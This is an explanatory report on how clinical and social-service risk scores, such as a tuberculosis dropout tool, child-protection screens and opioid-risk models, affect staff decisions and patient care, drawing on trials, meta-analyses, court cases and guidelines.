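Clinicians did better with AI than without it in all seven studies. But clinicians with AI did better than AI alone only in the last three, where the clinicians alone were already at least as good as the AI. The largest gain was in the smallest study, in which seven orthopaedists read 12 X-rays.

In the four studies where the AI outperformed clinicians, Campagner and colleagues' counts show that clinicians rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. When clinicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they still kept it 66% of the time, and this second situation was more common (2,016 cases, against 1,188). This points to a different problem from the one Campagner and colleagues suggest, which is that a strong AI can discourage people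 from correcting it. Like the staff in the 1,000 decisions, the clinicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not enough given that the AI was usually right when they disagreed.

A much larger body of research has the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in most of which a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. They measured differences in standard deviations, to put results from different tests on a common scale. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

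One of the experiments shows both results with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

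Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. This update leaves out simple predictive models, so it is less relevant to risk scores than the 2024 analysis. It also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, although those studies may have differed in other ways too.

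A tuberculosis programme therefore needs to know whether its health visitors or a tool such as PATO are better at predicting who will stop treatment. PATO's developers did not compare the two. If health visitors are better, the research suggests they will use PATO's list well and improve on it. If PATO is much better, their departures from the list may do more harm than good. Even then, staff would still have to phone patients and find out what is wrong, so the programme would only be choosing how much the tool influences whom they contact first.

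### What child-protection workers did with a faulty score

The best evidence from real work comes from American child-protection agencies, which are not clinical services. Their staff receive reports of possible child abuse or neglect and have time to investigate only some.

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20. The score used hundreds of facts from public records to estimate how likely a child was to enter foster care or be the subject of another report. If the estimate for foster care was high enough, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

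The county later found that a technical fault had fed wrong data into the model, often by replacing real figures with zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with recalculated scores showing what they should have been. Most errors were small, but some were large enough to change whether an investigation was mandatory.

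Workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they chose more of the families with high correct scores and fewer with low ones. But they often went against a score that was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. Families who should have had a mandatory investigation were about equally likely to get one however low the displayed score was.

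Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. In the highest band, they were clearly less likely to investigate families whose scores the fault had inflated, but there was no clear difference in the lower bands. They investigated 66% of all families the screen marked as mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those it marked by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers could still look at the original records, knew what the caller had said, and had learned the job without a score. New workers who have always worked with one might not do as well.

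The study also defines a wrong score narrowly, as one that differs from what the model would have calculated with the correct data. It shows that workers could compensate for bad data, which is a different skill from outperforming a model that works properly. Among the families workers investigated with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers chose well, but the agency's own staff also decided who was offered services, and could use the same records.

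Workers coped best with scores that were too low, which is encouraging for a treatment programme because these are the errors that leave patients without help. But a hotline worker must decide on every report, whereas a health visitor may have no reason to think about an unflagged patient.

### A trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar score in a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. The figures here come from their February 2026 revision. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could see scores only for randomly selected households. The trial covered 4,681 children.

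The score estimated a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. It was calculated from past records and did not include the new allegation. Teams were free to ignore it, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Children whose scores were available to the team later had fewer of the hospital visits that researchers associate with abuse and neglect. An index of six kinds of visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p=0.046), and injury admissions were 21% lower, at about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17 (p=0.068). These results are promising but not conclusive. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them into an index. They also found no clear change in repeat reports or in removals to foster care.

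The teams got these results by choosing better which children not to investigate, rather than by doing what the score suggested. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and they did not shift their investigations towards high-scoring children. But the children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer worrying hospital visits than the equivalent children in the control group. Investigators also found injuries in more of the children they visited.

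One possible explanation comes from the meeting notes. Teams discussed siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often when they had the score. Perhaps the score saved them from piecing together the family's history and left them more time to consider the new allegation.

There was also a good reason not to investigate every high-scoring family. The agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score in the previous year, and another visit might have achieved little. The score predicts who is at risk, which is also what Meehl's evidence is about, but staff have to decide whom a visit would help. For example, a health visitor may agree that a flagged man is at high risk but pass over him because his treatment supporter already phones him every day.

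Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams that could see the score did slightly better. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't prove that people and algorithm together beat the algorithm alone.

Requiring an investigation for every child with the top score probably wouldn't have helped much either. Among top-scoring children whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could (p=0.070 for the difference). Teams that could see the score apparently found most of the vulnerable children without being required to investigate every top-scoring child.

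A tuberculosis programme can't use these studies to estimate how often its staff will be right. Colorado's workers discussed every report in a group, while a health visitor often decides alone, and neither agency was trying to keep patients in treatment. But the same division of work should apply in a tuberculosis programme. The score summarised old records, and staff added new information. Colorado's teams also knew what went into the score. A health visitor who has spoken to her patient has new information too, but she can't see what went into PATO's flag.

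### Measuring overrides after staff have helped

To count right and wrong overrides, a programme needs to know the staff member's opinion before she saw the score, the tool's suggestion, what she did and what happened to the patient. Without her first opinion, nobody can tell whether she already agreed with the suggestion or deferred to it.

The raw share of correct overrides is also misleading when the outcome is as rare as loss to follow-up. About 91 of every 100 patients whom PATO flags stay in treatment, so a health visitor who dismissed flags at random would seem to be right about 91% of the time. If she added unflagged patients at random, only one or two in 100 would drop out, so she would seem to be wrong nearly every time. It is more useful to ask whether the flagged patients she dismisses drop out less often than those she follows up, and whether the unflagged patients she adds drop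 out more often than those she leaves.

Even this comparison can mislead, because staff change the outcomes they are trying to predict. Suppose health visitors follow up 100 of 200 flagged patients and set the other 100 aside. Without extra help, 12 patients in the first group and six in the second would stop treatment, so the staff have chosen well. Their help then keeps six of the 12 in treatment. The records now show that six patients in each group stopped treatment, as if the staff had chosen at random. PATO's precision appears to have fallen from 9% to 6% because the extra help worked.

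Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by looking at children the agency had not investigated, whose outcomes an investigation could not have affected. A treatment programme could do the same by randomly choosing which clinics see the scores and comparing the patients who received only standard care. If both groups of clinics give extra help to the same share of patients, fewer losses among the remaining patients at the clinics with scores would mean that the scores helped staff choose whom to help.

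A programme can also compare staff choices with the tool's by using the last place on a busy health visitor's list. When she has time for one more patient, the app could choose at random between her next pick and the tool's. The patient who misses out would still receive standard care. Over many such choices, the outcomes of the patients who missed out would show whether her picks or the tool's were at greater risk.

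All of these comparisons need large numbers. In the 1,000 decisions, 30 wrong overrides and 20 right ones could easily be bad luck, but 120 and 80 would be hard to explain that way. A programme that pools overrides across a district can also sort them by reason. If patients rarely drop out when staff dismissed the flag because they "spoke to the patient this week", but drop out as often as other flagged patients when staff gave no reason, supervisors will know to ask about the dismissals without a reason.

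## How can a programme ensure that no patient loses care because of a score?

Patients whom neither the staff nor the tool picks out are supposed to keep their standard care. Whether they do depends largely on where staff find the time for extra visits. A programme can add care for flagged patients without reducing anyone else's, or it can move existing care towards flagged patients. Both designs use the same model and list, so a programme that promises to add care, as PATO's developers did, can end up moving it without anyone deciding to.

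### Adding care or moving it

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 tuberculosis patients and its staff can make 400 home visits a month, an average of 0.4 per patient. A tool flags 200 patients, and the clinic decides to visit each of them every month. The other 800 patients share the remaining 200 visits, so their average falls to 0.25 each, a cut of 37.5%.

To keep these 800 patients at 0.4 visits a month each, staff would have to make 520 visits a month in total, which would take 30% more of their time. If flagged patients get a monthly visit on top of their usual ones, the total rises to 600.

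| What the clinic does | Visits per flagged patient | Visits per unflagged patient | Total visits a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 0.4 | 0.4 | 400 |
| Moves existing visits | 1 | 0.25 | 400 |
| Adds enough visits for every flagged patient to get one | 1 | 0.4 | 520 |
| Adds one visit to what flagged patients already get | 1.4 | 0.4 | 600 |

A clinic that can find some extra time, but less than 30%, can flag fewer patients. Raising one patient from 0.4 visits a month to 1 takes 0.6 of a visit, so 40 extra visits a month would cover about 67 patients, and the clinic should set the threshold to flag the top 7% instead of the top 20%. The clinic can also choose extra care that takes less time. If a visit takes an hour with travel and a phone call takes ten minutes, 200 extra calls take about 33 hours a month, compared with 120 hours for 120 extra visits.

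A programme that adopts PATO's 20% threshold still needs to ask its own health workers what they would stop doing to make the time.

When staff have no extra time, there is a serious case for moving visits to patients whom the score flags. Staff already choose whom to visit. *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data* describes a programme in Mumbai where patients confirm each dose by phoning a free number. Those who haven't taken their medicine by the afternoon get a text message. A health worker phones those who still don't take it, and may visit anyone who doesn't respond for several days. One worker may have more than 100 patients, and a score could help her choose better among them. Keeping to the old pattern also does harm, because some flagged patients leave treatment when an extra visit would have kept them in it.

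PATO's figures seem to support this case strongly. About 9% of flagged patients will be lost to follow-up, compared with 1.3% of unflagged patients, so a visit to a flagged patient is six to seven times as likely to reach someone who will drop out.

But the 1.3% was measured while unflagged patients were getting their usual visits. Suppose the extra visits save a quarter of the 17 or 18 flagged patients who would have dropped out, which is four or five people. If cutting visits to the other 800 raises their loss rate from 1.3% to just under 1.9%, the programme loses as many patients as it saves. PATO's published results don't show whether this would happen. Extra visits to the same person may also do less good than the first few, since the Mumbai team notes that repeated contact becomes less effective over time.

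Patients who lose visits can't easily object, because they don't know how many they would otherwise have had. Staff are unlikely to notice either, since four or five more losses among 800 patients could easily be due to chance.

A risk score estimates who is in danger, but it doesn't show what happens to people who get fewer visits, which the programme needs to know. The programme could find out by randomly assigning low-scoring patients either to keep their usual visits or to get fewer, with health workers free to restore visits if they see a reason. Detecting a rise in losses of the size above would take about 8,000 patients in each group, which is feasible for a state but not for a clinic. Until a programme has such evidence, adding care is much safer than moving it from one patient to another. Targeting a new service, such as the calls to mothers in an Indian trial, is easier to justify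 because nobody was already relying on it.

### Patients who are low-risk because of their care

In the 1990s, researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, trained on past records, predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than average (recounted in Caruana et al., *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). The prediction was accurate for patients who went to intensive care, but if a hospital had used it to send patients with asthma home, they would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

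The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rules this model had learned. They decided not to use their most accurate model, a neural network, on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could inspect it. A pattern like this would also be hard to spot in a model as complex as PATO.

Unrecorded home visits create the same danger in the Mumbai team's tuberculosis data. If a patient misses a week of doses, gets a visit and then takes a week of doses, a model trained on records that omit the visit would correctly predict that he will take his medicine and recommend no visit. The team writes that the model would "take resources away from exactly the patients who would benefit most".

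To solve this, the team trained the model only on periods when a home visit was unlikely. The programme's dashboard marks a patient as needing high attention after four missed doses in seven days. Staff in Mumbai had told the team that they prioritise patients who aren't taking their medicine, so the team assumed that only patients with this mark received visits. It then trained the model to predict which of the other patients would get the mark within the next week. Under that assumption, no visit could have affected the outcome before it was known.

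The resulting model found 22% more of these patients than a rule based on three missed calls, with the same rate of false alarms. But the assumption may not always hold. It fails when a health worker visits someone early because he sounded unwell on the phone, and her visit is then hidden in the data again.

This method would not work for PATO, which predicts over the whole course of treatment. When the Mumbai team built a second model to predict the final outcome of treatment, they could not screen out the effect of health workers, because nearly every patient meets them repeatedly over several months. The team points out that a model with this flaw can still validly guide care that staff provide in addition to their usual work. This is a second reason to add care instead of moving it: staff can learn from PATO's data who is likely to drop out despite usual care, but not who would be fine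 without it.

Programmes can also do harm by withholding care from patients with high scores. A hospital might, for example, refuse a bed to someone who is likely to abandon treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a policy can hurt patients while the model continues to look accurate. In one of its hypothetical examples, a model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours will not live long, so doctors give radiotherapy only to patients predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the untreated patients die sooner than they had to, and their deaths seem to confirm the prediction.

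A tuberculosis programme could make the same mistake. Suppose it stops offering hospital beds and food to flagged patients, and 30 of 200 then drop out instead of 18. PATO's precision rises from 9% to 15%. In the earlier example, extra help kept six more of the 200 flagged patients in treatment, and precision appeared to fall from 9% to 6%. A manager who judged the two programmes by precision would prefer the one that harmed patients.

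Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual outcomes, can mislead in a similar way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is equally well calibrated before and after it comes into use has not changed outcomes, and so has been useless for decisions. A programme therefore needs to measure how patients fare, because it can't infer this from how well the model predicts.

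### Patients whom the records miss

A patient may also score low because she has had too little care for her records to show what is wrong. The best-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. According to Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes* (2026), the algorithm used healthcare spending as a measure of need, and less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable needs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

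That algorithm predicted spending reasonably well, but spending was the wrong thing to predict. A tuberculosis programme that predicts loss to follow-up is predicting something closer to what it cares about, though its records may still be worse for some patients than for others.

The Gavi article on southern Africa argues that rural patients may be missing from health data because they find it harder to reach clinics, and that people who move between clinics or provinces may have incomplete histories because the computer systems don't connect. The article draws on a conceptual study, so it doesn't estimate how much these gaps affect the accuracy of scores. It suggests testing a tool separately in the rural and urban clinics that will use it, to see whether it misses more patients in one setting than in the other.

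Gaps in the records can raise or lower scores. Because PATO treats missing bank details as a sign of risk, a clinic that enters little information may get too many flags. In Mumbai, the dashboard wrongly marked nearly 15% of patients with a recorded outcome as high-risk. They had phoned in on fewer than a quarter of days but completed treatment successfully. These errors waste staff time. A model that bases scores on recorded illnesses or abnormal test results would make the more dangerous mistake of giving low scores to people who had not been tested.

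Some patients have no score, like the newcomers to treatment whom the national study in Haiti left out. If a clinic's software lists these unscored patients with the unflagged ones, staff may assume they are doing well, when the programme knows very little about them.

### When formulas cut care

Courts in two American states have heard cases about formulas that reduced disabled people's care. Both formulas assessed present needs rather than predicting outcomes, but they show what can happen when a calculation limits the care that staff can give.

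Arkansas pays for help at home with tasks such as washing and dressing for people whose disabilities would qualify them for a nursing home. Before 2016, nurses used their discretion to decide how many hours each person received. The state then introduced a formula that assigned people to groups by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs. The formula limited most people to fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The newspaper also reported that many of the programme's 8,800 recipients lost hours.

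Seven recipients won a temporary order stopping the state from cutting their hours. People in the case said that switching from nurses' assessments to an algorithm had reduced their hours by an average of 43%. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order and agreed that the cuts threatened irreparable harm. The trial judge later banned the formula, but lifted the ban after the state adopted a new rule and he found that it had followed the proper procedure this time. The Arkansas Supreme Court then dismissed the state's appeal because there was nothing left to decide. The case ended without settling whether a formula may determine how much care a disabled person gets.

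In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho ruled on a formula the state used to set the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. When some of them asked why their budgets had fallen, the state at first refused to explain because it considered the formula a trade secret. The judge found the formula too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process and ordered the state to fix it.

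nH Predict, the tool behind NaviHealth's length-of-stay targets, did make predictions, for patients in private Medicare Advantage plans. Ross and Herman describe what this kind of prediction could mean for a patient. The tool estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, a NaviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, although her notes from that month showed that she couldn't dress or get to the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

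Some patients will always take longer to recover than others like them. In a training document, NaviHealth told staff to ask "Why would this patient be any different?" if a nurse said that a patient was not safe to leave. The question is a good one if staff are free to act on the answer, because the nurse may know of a fall last night or an infected wound. NaviHealth says the document was meant to draw out such evidence, but case managers who accepted the nurse's answer too often would miss their targets.

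No court has yet established whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage, and UnitedHealth denies that it did. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but he allowed the plaintiffs to argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over documents about the tool's purpose and use, and about how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. The company does not have to hand over the source code or data.

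The order cites *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, as evidence that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and the tool in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but NaviHealth's managers and reviewers started at the same time as its software, so the increase doesn't show how much the prediction contributed.

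In August 2026, the two sides in the case were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and set trial readiness for about 6 December 2027. Humana, which also used NaviHealth, faces a similar suit.

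Medicare's regulator has told insurers that they can use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but can't end care because of the prediction alone. A clinician has to reassess the patient first. The same rule would suit a tuberculosis programme, provided the clinician has time to assess the patient properly and isn't given a target for agreeing with the tool.

### A guideline against rationing by score

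England's guidance on risk tools is much stricter for people who have harmed themselves. NICE's *Self-harm* (2022), a guideline from the body that advises the health service on treatment, tells staff not to use these tools to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. Staff also must not sort people into low, medium and high risk for any of these purposes. Instead, a mental health professional should discuss each person's needs, strengths and safety with them.

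The committee behind the guideline gave two main reasons. It judged that the tools can't predict accurately, so a wrong score may keep people from getting help and they may harm themselves again. It also thought that labels such as "low risk" suggest that a person's risk stays the same, when it can change quickly. The committee considered whether the categories might still help clinicians communicate with each other, but decided that the harms outweighed this benefit.

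Some researchers have criticised the evidence review behind these rules, and better models could weaken the argument based on accuracy. But NICE also holds that need should determine which services people get, which would apply even if a tool made perfect predictions. A man who is certain to finish his tuberculosis treatment may still be hungry, depressed or in pain from side effects, and a correct low score from PATO would not reduce his need for help.

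A tuberculosis programme can use scores to offer more care while following NICE in refusing to use them to withhold it. It doesn't have to copy the ban on prediction. The people PATO flags are much more likely than average to drop out, and a ban would leave them without the extra help.

### Protecting patients without a flag

The programme should begin by writing down the minimum care that every patient will receive, whatever their score. In the clinic with 1,000 patients, this could be a home visit at least every two and a half months (0.4 visits a month) and a phone call within two days of a missed refill. The minimum has to apply to each patient and not just on average, because staff could make 320 visits a month to the 800 unflagged patients, an average of 0.4 each, by seeing 160 of them twice and the other 640 not at all.

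The written minimum should also cover what happens when staff are away. Suppose a clinic has enough staff for 520 visits and a fifth of the staff fall ill. The rest can make 416 visits. Usual care for all 1,000 patients takes 400 of these, which leaves 16 extra visits for flagged patients. A programme might reasonably let a supervisor postpone some routine visits so that staff can see a flagged patient who has stopped taking her medicine. Without a written rule, health workers will probably keep up the visits their supervisors ask about, which are likely to be those to flagged patients.

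Scores should only be used to add care, so software shouldn't let managers sort patients from the lowest score up to find visits to cut. A health worker should also speak to a patient before her extra care ends. If her score falls because weekly calls are helping her, stopping the calls as soon as her flag disappears would repeat the mistake in the asthma example.

This rule restricts how programmes use scores, but clinicians can still reduce care for other reasons, such as when they have examined an HIV patient and found her stable.

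Patients without a flag also need a way to get the same extra help as those with one. NICE's advice to primary-care staff on when to prioritise a mental health referral is a useful model. The reasons include rising distress, a patient's request for more support, and concern from the family or the person doing the assessment, none of which requires a score. A tuberculosis programme could accept similar requests from patients, relatives, treatment supporters and health visitors. For food kits like those in Haryana, it could test need directly, such as by weight or household income, so that a hungry patient with a low score could qualify.

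A right to appeal does little to protect patients if few of them use it. Potter reports that, according to the complaint against UnitedHealth, patients who challenged a denial based on nH Predict won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, if 10,000 patients lost coverage, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. The right to appeal would do nothing for the other 9,980, however many of them had a good case. The tool's error rate across all patients could be much lower than the 90% people often quote, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

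Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage as a whole, where patients and their doctors challenged about 12% of the 3.2 million refusals of advance approval in 2023 and won more than 80% of the time. KFF, a health policy research organisation, suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to give way on those they receive, because losing at the next stage would hurt their quality ratings. If so, appeals help the patients who make them but do not improve the original decisions. LeadingAge (2026), which represents nursing homes and other care providers, reports that two senators wrote to three large insurers in July 2026 after federal inspectors found that barriers to this kind of care had continued and in some cases grown.

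Appeals can also be decided too late. Ross and Herman describe Dolores Millam, whose insurer stopped paying for her nursing home when she still couldn't put weight on her broken leg. A judge ruled in her favour about a month after she had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000. A tuberculosis programme should have someone other than the patient's usual health worker decide an appeal within a few days, and should continue any existing care until then. This works for decisions that patients can see, such as the refusal of a food kit, but they can't appeal against the loss of a visit they didn't know they were due.

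The programme therefore has to measure lost care directly. It should start counting visits and calls to all patients several months before it introduces the tool, and then follow the figures for patients without a flag. These counts give a much earlier warning than outcomes do. In the clinic with 1,000 patients, a cut from 0.4 to 0.25 visits per unflagged patient would show up within a month as a fall from 320 visits to 200. The rise in losses that would cancel out the tool's benefit, from 10 or 11 patients to about 15, would be almost impossible to tell from chance.

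The programme should also check how many unflagged patients had no contact, and whether women or people in remote villages lost more care than others. Visits may fall for other reasons, such as floods or unfilled posts, so it helps to compare clinics that have the tool with clinics still waiting for it.

Records alone may mislead, since health workers in Mumbai rarely recorded their visits. If an app reminds staff to log contacts with flagged patients only, care for everyone else may seem to fall when it hasn't, or a real fall may go unnoticed because the records were always poor. The programme could check by phoning 50 randomly chosen unflagged patients each month and asking when they last saw or spoke to a health worker. If the calls show that these patients are getting less care than before, the programme should hire more staff or raise the threshold, so that fewer flagged patients compete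 for the same visits.

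## What happened to patients when health systems introduced risk tools?

Patients may not do any better even when a tool predicts well and staff use it sensibly. Few health systems have checked whether they do. The largest studies come from general practices in Wales and from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. There is much less evidence from Africa and Asia, where tuberculosis and HIV programmes could make the most use of such tools.

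### A score for Welsh general practitioners

In 2013 and 2014, 32 general practices in south Wales took part in PRISMATIC, a stepped-wedge trial of a tool called PRISM. PRISM uses 37 facts, mostly from health records, to estimate each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. It was meant to help doctors identify patients nearing a crisis and keep them out of hospital. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018, *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*) followed 230,099 people while 11 groups of practices received the software in random order.

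Snooks and colleagues report that emergency admissions rose by 1% once practices had the tool. Emergency department attendances and time in hospital each rose by 3%, and outpatient visits rose by 5%. The cost of care rose by £76 per person per year (95% confidence interval £46 to £106), although the tool itself cost 11p per person. They found no sign of a change in deaths.

The 1% comes from an analysis on a logarithmic scale, which stops a few patients with very many admissions from dominating the result. In plain counts, the adjusted increase was about 3%, or five admissions a year per 1,000 people on top of about 160. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, whom PRISM was meant to help, admissions rose on the logarithmic scale but fell slightly in plain counts. This could happen if more of these patients went into hospital once while fewer went in repeatedly.

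The research team gave each practice two hours of training and suggested home visits and team meetings for patients at risk, but let the practices decide how and when to use the scores. A government payment scheme was more demanding. To be paid, a practice had to list the 5% of patients at highest risk, review a tenth of them, write a plan for each patient reviewed, and hold at least four meetings a year about their care (Evans, Dale and colleagues, 2021, *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*). Practices in the trial did not have to review anyone until their software arrived, so the trial can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the duty to review.

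Evans and colleagues interviewed doctors and managers at 18 of the practices, soon after the software arrived and again at the end. Most had used PRISM mainly to earn the payment. They printed a list of the highest-scoring patients, worked through it over a few weeks and then stopped. One doctor called PRISM "a useful tool to achieve points, more than anything else". Staff logged in about eight times per practice during the trial, and by the second interview only two practices were still using the tool after sending in their reports.

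The reviews led to small changes, such as an extra home visit, a new prescription, or a pack of emergency drugs to keep at home over the weekend. A few practices added a pop-up to the files of high-risk patients so that receptionists would offer them early appointments. Doctors already knew most of the people on the list, and some thought they could have done more for patients at medium risk. They also had little to offer patients. The planned increase in practices' access to community care teams never happened, and one doctor got almost no response from the district nurses.

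Hospital use may have risen because doctors who called patients in found illness that needed treatment. One doctor said, "we ended up admitting them because we'd seen them and they looked unwell". If those patients needed a hospital bed, admitting them was good care rather than a failure of the tool. Evans and colleagues also suggest that high scores may have made doctors more cautious, that the extra attention may have made patients more aware of their poor health, or that doctors may have had less time for other patients.

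The costs help to choose between these explanations. The last column of the table shows the extra cost per person multiplied by the number of people in each group.

| Patients by PRISM score | People | Extra cost per person per year (95% confidence interval) | Share of the total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 80% | 182,955 | £61 (£38 to £84) | 61% |
| Next 15% | 34,311 | £137 (£22 to £252) | 26% |
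| Next 4.5% | 10,292 | £134 (−£210 to £477) | 8% |
| Highest 0.5% | 1,129 | £908 (−£810 to £2,625) | 6% |

Practices had to review about 0.5% of their patients. The highest-scoring 0.5% accounted for about 6% of the extra cost, or about a sixth at the top of the interval. Extra admissions among the patients doctors reviewed therefore can't be the main reason costs rose.

Neglect of other patients would fit the table better, but a few weeks' work on a short list of patients seems unlikely to add £17 million a year to the cost of caring for 230,000 people. Something else may have been pushing up hospital use at the same time. Snooks and colleagues adjusted for the season and the general trend, but with only 11 groups of practices to randomise, a local change in two or three of them could distort the comparison more than the narrow confidence intervals suggest.

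PRISMATIC is good evidence that a score and a payment did not produce the savings the health service wanted, but weaker evidence that the score did harm. A survey of patients does not show whether it did. Those with access to the tool reported slightly better physical health and slightly lower satisfaction, but low-risk patients in the same survey apparently had worse physical health than high-risk ones, which casts doubt on the measurements.

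England introduced a similar scheme on a much larger scale. Its health service committed £480 million between 2014 and 2017 to pay practices for managing high-risk patients, and more than 95% of practices joined. According to Snooks and colleagues, a planned national evaluation never took place.

### Compulsory reviews for veterans on opioids

Opioids are strong painkillers that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. In March 2018, the Veterans Health Administration ordered its medical centres to review the care of some patients with opioid prescriptions. It selected these patients using STORM (Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation), a model that estimates each patient's risk of an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year.

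According to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019), staff had to review the patient's risk factors, on a screen or in other records, and decide whether the patient needed anything more, such as a referral to a pain specialist or a kit of naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. They could conclude that nothing should change, but they had to record the review and any action in a standard note.

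The order first covered patients in the top 1% of risk scores. The administration then widened it to the top 5%, in February 2019 at a randomly chosen half of its 140 medical centres and in August 2019 at the rest. This let researchers compare patients in the top 5% but not the top 1% before and after the order covered them. They studied 44,042 such patients for up to 127 days each.

Staff could already see these patients' scores in STORM before the order covered them. The trial therefore comes close to comparing a score alone with a score plus a duty to review, although patients who came under the order also moved to the "very high" risk category. The table shows the unadjusted rates beside the main adjusted results, which come from a profile by AHRQ, a US government agency, titled *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022).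 An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less likely under the duty to review.

| | Score only | Score and duty to review | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a case review | 4.2% | 29.8% | 5.13 (3.64 to 7.23) |
| Had a serious adverse event on record | 12.2% | 12.2% | 0.99 (no clear difference) |
| Died from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.93) |

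The order clearly increased the share of patients whom staff reviewed, from about one in 24 with only a score on the screen to nearly one in three. Most patients covered by the order still had no review on record during the follow-up.

It is less certain that the reviews saved lives. The odds of dying were 22% lower under the duty after the researchers adjusted for the month, the medical centre and the patients' characteristics, but the unadjusted death rates were almost the same. There were good reasons to adjust, because patients under the duty entered the trial later on average, and researchers stopped following control patients when their centre switched, so deaths among some of them were counted over a shorter period. Even so, the result depends heavily on the statistical model.

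The researchers also added deaths as an outcome after the trial had begun. Their original outcome was serious adverse events, which included overdoses, suicide attempts, falls and other accidents, and these did not become less common. The researchers suggest that the reviews may have led staff to notice and record more of these events, which are easier to miss than deaths, and that this could have hidden a real decrease.

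The effect on deaths is also surprisingly large. If 6.9% of patients died and the duty had lowered the odds by 22%, about 8.7% would have died without it, a difference of nearly two deaths per 100 patients. But the duty produced only about 26 extra reviews per 100 patients. If the extra reviews alone made the difference, and staff had not picked out the patients in most danger, those reviews would have had to prevent about four-fifths of the deaths among the patients who received them. For the smallest effect in the interval, the share is about a quarter, which is more plausible. Moving to the "very high" category may also have prompted some doctors to act without a formal review. Patients under the duty received an average of 0.5 more safety measures, such as a naloxone kit or a drug test.

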